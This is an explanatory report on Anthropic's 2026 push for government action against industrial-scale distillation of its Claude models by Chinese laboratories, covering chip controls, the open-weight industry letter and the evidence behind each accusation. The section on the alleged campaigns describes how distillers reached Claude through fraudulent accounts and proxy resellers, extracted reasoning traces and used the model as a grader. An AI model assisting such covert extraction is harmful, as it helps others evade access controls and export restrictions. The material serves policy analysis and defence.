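# Anthropic's July 2026 call for government action against model distillation

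## What is model distillation, and why did it become a political question in July 2026?

Model distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own products. It became a political question in July 2026, when a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using it to copy a model built by the American company Anthropic. On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", Anthropic's term for covert, organised distillation of a rival's model through very large numbers of queries and accounts.

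### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In July 2026 the usual examples were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are closed models, which means the developer keeps control of them and sells access. A customer's software sends queries to the model and receives replies through a paid connection called an API (application programming interface). The customer never receives the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that the developer adjusted during training and that determine every reply.

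The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then download, study and alter the model, but the largest ones are hard to run. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), and Moonshot AI recommends running the model on a cluster of 64 or more AI chips (*Kimi K3*, 2026), so most users will rent it from a hosting company. Publication is also permanent, because nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. The seller of a closed model, by contrast, can cut off a customer or add a safeguard after release.

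### Accepted and disputed distillation

The French company Mistral gave a clear example of accepted distillation in January 2026. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral's engineers shrank one of the company's own models, Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. They first cut the parts that seemed to matter least, which left a damaged model of 14 billion parameters. They then trained this smaller model to match the probabilities that the original assigned to each possible next piece of text. They repeated both steps to make models of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, with the original as the teacher each time.

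Mistral trained the student models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. The students needed less text partly because they inherited weights from their parent model, which an outsider cannot do through an API. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4 and its parent 81.0. Mistral did not need anyone's permission because it owned both the teacher and the student models.

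In the disputed kind of distillation, a company sends a large number of queries to a rival's model and trains its own model on the replies. Most leading sellers of closed models forbid this, as CNN reported in February 2026, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. That month, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of doing it anyway. It made the accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which also describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method and notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models.

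Hardly anybody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. The disagreement is about permission, and the US government also considers scale and secrecy. According to Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China*, officials treat small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of development. They call it theft when a company works on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts, evasive methods of access or breaches of an American company's terms. These categories leave some cases unclear. For example, a start-up might quietly train a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers, against its contract, which would be small-scale but unauthorised distillation.

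### Why chip controls made it a matter of state

Distillation concerns the Treasury secretary, and not just the company whose terms of service it breaches, because of its effect on export controls, the government limits on selling goods and technology abroad. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, reasoning that a developer needs enormous numbers of them to train a frontier model from scratch. Distillation lets a developer avoid part of that requirement. The teacher's developer has already used the computing power, and the student's developer gets some of the benefit as text sent over the internet, which does not pass through customs.

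Anthropic also argued in February that observers misread fast Chinese progress as proof that chip controls do not work, when much of that progress came from American models. It added that the controls are still worth having because large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Anthropic is an interested party, and Moonshot instead credits K3 to changes in design and training that, by its estimate, made the model about 2.5 times more efficient to scale up than its predecessor, Kimi K2. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can have good engineers and also copy. Their relative weight matters for policy, because stopping distillation would restore little of the American lead if engineering explains most of the progress.

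### From Kimi K3 to the accusation

Officials in Washington were already concerned about distillation. In April 2026 the White House science office issued a memo on the subject, which Bloomberg, in *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026), called the first major US response to the companies' complaints. On 15 July Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, reported weeks of rumors that the White House would soon act on Chinese open models.

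Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, 16 July. At first customers could use it only through Moonshot's apps and paid API, but the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by Moonshot's account the largest open model yet. Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but it came close enough to cause alarm. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), it beat both of them, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models, at a cost roughly 40% lower. But a week after the launch, British and American government testers jointly found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

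*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026), published on 20 July, turned a product launch into a fight over regulation. Unnamed sources told Axios that parts of the administration had tried more than once to limit Chinese open models and were trying again. They said that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would require a licence to supply them with controlled US goods and technology. The White House had considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of them had since left, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new opportunity. The sources mostly described steps short of a ban, such as procurement rules and public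 pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios.

One of those sources also said that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, had publicly written the day before that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios printed both charges without a named company or a document to support them. Amodei denied the suspicion a week later, but only on Anthropic's behalf.

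On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*). He also said Moonshot had used Nvidia systems in Thailand that US rules bar from sale to Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the charges "entirely unfounded" (Nusca, 2026, *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing 'industrial distillation' problem*).

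By then two separate questions had become linked: whether Americans should be free to use Chinese open-weight models, and whether Chinese companies build their models by improper copying. A developer can distil a rival's model and keep the result closed, or publish open weights without having copied anyone. But K3 was an open-weight model accused of being a copy, so any penalty on Moonshot for the copying might also cut off Americans who wanted the model. Supporters of open models feared that result. Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, also reported their warning that treating distillation as theft could restrict even open-weight models whose developers had worked independently.

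### The industry letter of 24 July

Two days after the accusation, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to the software developer Simon Willison, Microsoft coordinated it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. The first signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face (which runs the main website for sharing open models), the Linux Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, were not among them.

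The signatories asked policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that open weights let a business or university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers who hold the weights are not locked in to one supplier. On safety, they admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the text mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

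The letter also contains a paragraph on distillation, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found surprising. The signatories described distillation as a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models, and they urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with misappropriation. They acknowledged that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raised legitimate concerns, but wrote that governments should address these through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" without restricting the technique itself.

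This position is more cautious than the headlines suggested, and Amodei later endorsed its remedy in the same words. But much depends on what "unlawful" means, and the signatories did not say whether it covers training on a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms of service, which is the conduct Anthropic complains of.

### Who joined, and who did not

Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic did not, making it the only US frontier lab to stay out, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

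Reports of the number of signatories differ widely because the organisers kept adding names:

| Date | Signatories | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | The letter as first published |
| About 27 July | 77 | PPC Land, a trade publication |
| 28 July | "more than 50" technology companies | eWeek |
| 2 August | 235 | Willison |
| 3 August | more than 270 | Microsoft |

PPC Land reported 77 signatories as of 24 July, but its list includes Google and OpenAI, which had not yet signed that morning. The less precise figure in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) was probably already out of date when it appeared. The latest count comes from the copy of the letter on Microsoft's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which still did not list Anthropic.

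Nearly everyone involved had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted the lofty language on all sides and described the motives. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. Replit, a coding company that signed on the first day, builds its service on other firms' models and gains when they get cheaper. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would face one less cheap competitor if Washington shut Moonshot out. Google's interests are more mixed, since its parent company, Alphabet, holds a stake in Anthropic large enough to have raised Alphabet's profits that quarter. These motives don't establish whether Moonshot copied Fable, or how much it gained if it did.

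OpenAI signed the letter even though it sells mostly closed models and in February had accused DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, of distillation. Forlini guesses that it feared a government that dictates which models companies may offer. A simpler explanation is that a company could sign the letter and oppose a ban on open weights while still objecting to rivals who distil its models without permission. Signing did not commit OpenAI or Google to the view that Moonshot had done nothing wrong.

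On Monday 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face, as it had promised, after which no American measure could fully withdraw the model. Late that day Amodei answered both the letter and the critics in a post Anthropic published on its position on open-weights models. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning such models, and he asked for three other measures, including action against industrial-scale distillation.

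## What did Anthropic ask governments to do?

In his post of 27 July, Amodei called for an end to sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. He was least specific about distillation, asking for "policy interventions to deter this behavior" without describing any. Anthropic had been more specific in a policy paper in May and a letter to two senators in June.

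### Two fears

Amodei built the post around two "nightmare scenarios", which he had set out in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He named the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. To show that the US government shares the concern, he quoted a speech by Vice President Vance and the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment.

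His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act on aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because it is hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

Amodei also disagreed on this point with Nvidia and the other signatories of the open letter, who held that wide access to capable models helps defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence takes years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. He wanted models tested before release to settle such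 questions.

### Why he thought a ban would miss both

Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei argued that a ban would address neither fear, because a Chinese model that gives the army an advantage does so whether or not its weights are public or American businesses use it. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the People's Liberation Army, for drones, and the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

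As for misuse, a rule that binds only legitimate US businesses would not stop the people likely to attempt a biological attack, because it would not apply to them. Amodei admitted that a ban would have one effect, protecting American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal.

Amodei's argument works for the two fears he named, but officials had other reasons to consider restrictions. One was the security of American companies that run Chinese models, the subject of the hosting order the White House had considered. Another appears in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures for the competition between the United States and China. It treats worldwide adoption of AI as one of four fronts in that competition, and warns that cheap, "good enough" Chinese models could give Beijing influence over foreign markets. Its remedy is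 to promote exports of American AI, so it does not contradict Amodei's denial. But a reader who accepts its account of adoption has a reason to support restricting Chinese models that Amodei did not address.

### Which measure answers which fear

Amodei called chip controls the most efficient and direct way to deal with his first fear. He relied on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. China makes few advanced chips, so he concluded that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He added that the controls would help indirectly against misuse by hampering the training of models that US law cannot reach.

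He also wanted action against smuggling and "workarounds". Anthropic had given examples of both in May. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Current controls do not prevent this because they cover chip sales, not remote access.

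Critics of chip controls argue that the controls mainly encourage China to build up its own chip industry, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* noted. Anthropic said in May that it saw little evidence of this, citing an analysis that put the total computing power of Huawei's chip output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures are good evidence for the next year or two, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, when the critics expect the harm to appear.

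Amodei proposed mandatory testing to address the second fear. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, would be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thought the idea was close to a consensus. The administration had moved towards it in June, when, according to PPC Land, President Trump signed an order reviving a pre-release safety review that he had abolished 17 months earlier. PPC Land also pointed out that Anthropic was asking for tests that the administration would run while in court against it over a Pentagon blacklisting.

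Amodei did not define "sufficiently capable" or say who should do the testing. Anthropic's separate proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, covers how governments should handle catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

Amodei also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective. That would require China's agreement, but his other two measures are meant to hold China back. He thought limited cooperation was possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. In May, Anthropic had gone further and argued that such cooperation is most likely when the United States has a large lead. That may be right, but a government that cannot buy chips might also see less reason to let foreigners influence how it tests its models.

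Amodei did not assign the distillation crackdown to either fear. The reasons he gave for it, however, all concern the first.

### The argument about distillation

His case takes up one paragraph of the post that Anthropic published, and it comes down to four premises:

1. Distillation needs much less computing power than training a model from scratch.
2. Chinese developers can therefore build much better models than their supply of chips would ordinarily allow, and so partly evade the chip controls.
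3. Distillation does not give China models as good as the best American ones, or better, but it can bring China within a few months of them.
4. An authoritarian state that wants to overtake the United States backs these operations, and this matters far more than whether the resulting models have open weights.

He concluded from these that governments should deter the practice, but that a blanket ban on open-weight models is the wrong way to do it.

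The first premise is a technical claim, and people disagree about how much computing power distillation saves. If the first premise is true, the second follows fairly directly.

The third premise fits poorly with Amodei's main fear, which is that an authoritarian state will have more powerful models than the United States. By his own account, distillation cannot put such a state ahead. If all that matters is who is ahead, chip controls do the most to keep the United States there, and distillation is a lesser problem. A crackdown on distillation is important only if the size of the lead matters too. Amodei did not argue that in July, but Anthropic had in May.

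In the May paper, Anthropic estimated that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it dealt with both chips and distillation. That lead would give democracies time to set rules for each new capability before China acquired it. In a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety work, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also worried that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster. It wrote that a new military capability, such as autonomous targeting, could reach the field in weeks.

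Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum on 15 July that the United States was six to nine months ahead on average (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Without distillation, he said, it could have been "a year to 18 months ahead". On those figures, distillation has cut the lead in half. But Anthropic has an interest in the matter, and the estimate is of something that did not happen, so it is best treated as a rough guess.

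Amodei gave no evidence for the fourth premise, and Anthropic's other publications support a weaker claim. In February, Anthropic traced distillation campaigns to particular laboratories and, in one case, to individual researchers. It also referred to laboratories controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, but a government can control a company without ordering or paying for everything it does. In its June letter, Anthropic cited the Pentagon's decision two days earlier to list Alibaba as a Chinese military company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba denies any military affiliation and has sued to be removed from the list.

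The choice of remedy depends partly on whether a state directs distillation or tolerates it, because a company that wants foreign customers and investors has much more to lose from American penalties than a state programme does.

Anthropic's reasons for objecting to distillation had also shifted since February. It had then put safety first, arguing that a model built by illicit distillation is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against misuse, and that the risk multiplies if the developer then publishes the weights. This is Amodei's second fear, but in July he left it out of the case against distillation and called open weights "far less relevant" than state backing. The two views are compatible, but the July version better suited a post meant to show that Anthropic did not oppose open weights. The company returned to the argument about safeguards in September.

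### What Amodei left open

The post was not specific enough for a legislator to draft a bill from it. Amodei named no statute to pass or amend, no penalty and no enforcement agency. He discussed only China and did not say whether the crackdown should also apply to an American company that did the same thing.

He did not define "industrial-scale" either, and Anthropic has used the term for campaigns of very different sizes. In February it used the term for a campaign of just over 150,000 exchanges (queries with their replies), which it attributed to DeepSeek. By September it had attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about a thousand times as many.

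*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published that month, defines illicit distillation as the secret and unauthorised copying of one model's capabilities into another on an industrial scale. Secrecy and lack of permission are fairly easy to test for, because a company that uses false identities and stolen payment cards is plainly hiding something and has no permission. The term "industrial scale" is left undefined. A start-up that quietly trains a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers would presumably fall outside the definition, but a company that used 100,000 could not be sure.

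In a footnote, Amodei explained why he wanted governments to help. According to PPC Land's summary, Anthropic bans the accounts it catches, but it can often identify them only after a good deal of distillation has taken place. The distillers use large numbers of fake accounts, which makes them hard to keep up with, and no company can solve the problem alone. Amodei conceded that a crackdown would be "challenging", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). Chhabra had said at Aspen that Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week". Neither outlet's account of the footnote mentions a particular law or penalty.

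In the post, Amodei also called the industry letter's remedy, "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", the same measure as his own, but the two sides may not mean the same thing by it. Nvidia and the other signatories did not define "unlawful", so a company could sign the letter believing that existing law is enough. Anthropic's May paper shows that it wanted Congress to legislate on what counts as unlawful. The term "commercial frameworks" is even vaguer. It could mean contracts, identity checks on customers, or licences that let a rival pay to train on a model's outputs, and neither Amodei nor the signatories explained it.

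### Anthropic's more specific requests

Anthropic's first public appeal on the subject in 2026 was as general as Amodei's. On 23 February, in a post accusing three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry, policymakers and the wider AI community. It also wanted cloud providers involved, because distillers reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API. The post gave policymakers no specific task, and the practical measures it described were Anthropic's own, such as detecting suspicious traffic and tightening checks on accounts for students, researchers and start-ups.

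The May paper went furthest. Anthropic released it on the 14th, during President Trump's trip to China, as the Institute for Law & AI noted, and addressed its proposals to Congress and the executive branch. On distillation it suggested three kinds of action:

- measures to punish and discourage distillation attacks by Chinese laboratories;
- a "legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal";
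- help for American laboratories to share threat intelligence and technical information with one another and with the government.

Anthropic asked Congress for "clarification" that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that it did not consider the law settled, even though elsewhere in the paper it called them "systematic industrial espionage". Export controls offered little help because, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, they do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

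Anthropic put these proposals under a heading that also included restricting access to models, a broader aim than stopping distillation. In the same paper, it complained that Chinese laboratories use American models as tools in their own research. A restriction on access would also affect an engineer in Beijing who asks Claude to fix a bug in training software, even though that isn't distillation.

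On June 10, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles legislation on export controls. The committee had an upcoming hearing on AI, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Most coverage of the letter focused on its accusation against Alibaba, but Anthropic also warned the senators that distillation could help China reach the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. Anthropic had released that model only to selected partners in April because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own.

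The letter contained at least two requests. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to limit China's access to advanced American computing power through export controls, and to clarify antitrust rules so that US laboratories could share information about detecting and preventing distillation.

Antitrust law is relevant because the laboratories are competitors. If Anthropic bans several thousand accounts belonging to one proxy reseller, a business that resells access to a model through accounts it controls, the reseller can move its traffic to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic could warn them and share the payment details and internet addresses it has collected. But if all three companies then refuse to serve the reseller, they may look like competitors who have agreed on a boycott. Anthropic was already sharing technical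 indicators with other laboratories in February, so in June it presumably wanted legal certainty and room to share more.

Reports differ on whom Anthropic asked for that certainty. The Next Web reported that it urged the Trump administration to clarify its antitrust guidelines, while RANE reported that it asked Congress. The administration could issue guidance quickly, but guidance does not bind courts, and a later administration could withdraw it. An exemption passed by Congress would take longer to obtain but would be harder to undo.

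A bill that would create such an exemption appeared on 23 July, four days before Amodei's post. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let companies share information in good faith about AI security risks, including distillation, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Schiff's office listed Google among the bill's endorsers, but not Anthropic. This does not show that Anthropic opposed the bill, which matches what it had asked for in June. But Amodei did not mention the bill, although it was a concrete example of a targeted legal measure.

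The day after his post, Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as Willison reported. The request did not concern distillation. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic described further distillation campaigns and its defences against them, and made no new request to governments.

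| Date (2026) | Where Anthropic or Amodei made the request | What they asked for | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Post on distillation attacks | Rapid, coordinated action against distillation | AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers |
| 14 May | Policy paper, *2028* | Tighter chip controls; a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal; punishment; information sharing | Congress and the executive branch |
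| 10 June | Letter on Alibaba | Export controls on computing power; clearer antitrust rules for information sharing | Senators Scott and Warren; also the Trump administration, according to The Next Web |
| 27 July | Amodei's post on open-weight models | Chip controls; "policy interventions" against industrial-scale distillation; mandatory safety testing | No one in particular |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by Amodei | Support for international tools to pace automated AI development | The US government |

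Anthropic's proposal for a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal appears only in the May paper. Amodei's post and press accounts of the June letter do not mention it, although it would change a distiller's legal position more than any of the other proposals.

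## Which companies did Anthropic accuse, and on what evidence?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, and in June it accused a fourth, Alibaba. Amodei named none of them in his 27 July post. Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from its own account records, which it has described but not published. The White House, rather than Anthropic, accused Moonshot of using Fable to develop Kimi K3, and it gave even less detail.

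### The four alleged campaigns

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Skills the queries targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of a total of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds", part of the same total | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
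| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the same total | Coding, using and coordinating tools |
| Alibaba (operators linked to its Qwen laboratory) | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks |

DeepSeek is the best-known company in the February accusation but by far the smallest case, with less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted that month. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who helped build the open model Olmo 3, suggested that Anthropic listed DeepSeek first because Americans had heard of it. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 samples barely amounted to a substantial experiment, and guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing.

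Anthropic described three kinds of DeepSeek queries. In some, the user gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which produces step-by-step training examples. In others, Claude graded answers against a marking scheme, so it could serve as a reward model, the part of a training system that scores a student model's attempts. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

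Moonshot targeted a wider range of skills. Most were "agentic", meaning that the model carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In a later phase, Anthropic wrote, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. If Moonshot used fewer than a thousand accounts, as "hundreds" implies, they sent an average of more than 3,400 queries each.

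Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The speed of the switch proves little by itself, since an ordinary customer might also move quickly to a better model. But Anthropic also wrote that the timing of the traffic matched MiniMax's public product roadmap.

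Lambert estimated how much training data the February figures represented. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of examples for one stage of Olmo 3's training. He concluded that the two companies had taken enough to improve their models meaningfully, though he doubted it was crucial to their success. His estimate depends on the assumed length of an exchange, which Anthropic did not disclose.

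Anthropic accused Alibaba in its June letter to the two senators, which reached the press two weeks later. According to The Next Web, this was the first time Anthropic had named a major Chinese technology conglomerate, and the alleged campaign was larger than the other three combined. Anthropic pointed out that the campaign took place after the White House had objected to distillation in an April memo.

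The Alibaba figures also suggest why such campaigns are hard to spot. Spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, and Anthropic would have closed some along the way, but a company that looked at one account at a time could still easily miss the whole operation.

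Anthropic seems to have worded its June accusation more carefully than those in February, when it named laboratories outright. It blamed operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and Qwen, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. These could be employees, contractors or suppliers. Neither Reuters nor The Next Web reported how Anthropic had made the connection. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to discuss specifics, and Alibaba did not comment.

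### The resellers in between

Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries, so none of the four could simply have opened an account. It says they used proxy resellers, and it found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

A reseller's motives differ from a laboratory's, since it makes money on every query and doesn't need to know whether the customer is training a model or writing a school essay. The same network may serve both, and Anthropic found distillation queries mixed with those of unrelated customers.

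This mixing makes Anthropic's totals uncertain, because the company did not explain how it separated a laboratory's queries from those of a reseller's other customers. The totals are too high if it counted some of those customers' queries by mistake, and too low if it missed accounts. Lambert noted that nobody outside knows how much the laboratories used Claude, or other American models, without being caught.

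Resellers also make it harder to infer distillation from access. A Moonshot employee who only wanted Claude's help with a spreadsheet would have had to use a reseller too, and would have broken the same rules. Evidence that a laboratory's staff used Claude through false accounts therefore shows that they breached Anthropic's terms, but not what they did with the answers.

### How Anthropic traced the queries

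Anthropic claims that thousands of accounts acted together, that a particular laboratory was behind them, and that the laboratory wanted the replies as training data. It wrote that it had attributed each of the February campaigns "with high confidence", but its evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Anthropic's evidence of coordination is the most straightforward. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent queries in identical patterns and were active at coordinated times, as if someone were dividing one job among them. Anthropic also correlated IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. Such records can show that thousands of supposedly separate customers are one operation, but not necessarily who is in charge, since a reseller's accounts would share addresses and payment methods whoever the final customer was.

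Anthropic identified the laboratories mainly from request metadata, the information that accompanies a query apart from its text. It used metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. In the MiniMax case it combined metadata with "infrastructure indicators", a term it did not define. In some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but Anthropic did not name the partners or the cases. A match with senior employees is strong evidence if the metadata is reliable, but Anthropic did not disclose which details matched, so outsiders cannot judge whether someone else could have produced them.

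The purpose of the queries largely has to be inferred. One example Anthropic gave, based on prompts it had seen, was an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support every conclusion with transparent reasoning. A single customer might send that for innocent reasons. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Repetition alone would be weak evidence, because any company that builds a product on Claude sends the same instructions thousands of times a day. But an honest company has little reason to spread them over hundreds of false accounts, or to ask for the reasoning behind answers it already has.

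Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It published totals, descriptions and that one approximate prompt, but no logs, account details or internet addresses. It may have good reasons for withholding these, since a detailed account would show distillers how they were detected and might expose information about other customers. But readers have to trust Anthropic's analysis, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

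Anthropic says it shared technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies. They are better placed than the public to check the accusations because they can compare these indicators with their own records. The public can compare the alleged timing with the companies' product releases and test the resulting models for signs that they were trained on Claude's outputs. A lawsuit might reveal more, since the defendants could demand Anthropic's records and challenge them. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not announced a suit against the three laboratories by 24 February.

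### OpenAI's separate accusation

On 12 February, 11 days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI made a similar accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It alleged "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models by DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report in the *Taipei Times* (2026). OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions by routing queries through third parties. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, The News reported. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

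OpenAI and Microsoft had already made a similar accusation. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, they said that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). FDD is a Washington research institute that favours tougher protection against Chinese espionage. Its brief adds that OpenAI also blamed unauthorised resellers in the 2026 memo. OpenAI and Anthropic thus described much the same route to their models.

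OpenAI's memo makes the case against DeepSeek more credible, because OpenAI could draw on its own records. Its claim about purpose is also more direct than Anthropic's, because it describes code written to collect outputs for distillation, which is harder to explain innocently than a pattern of queries. But OpenAI did not publish its records either, and the two accusations may not be fully independent, since Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories. The reported extracts concern DeepSeek, for which Anthropic's own numbers are smallest, and do not help confirm the much larger campaigns attributed to MiniMax and Alibaba.

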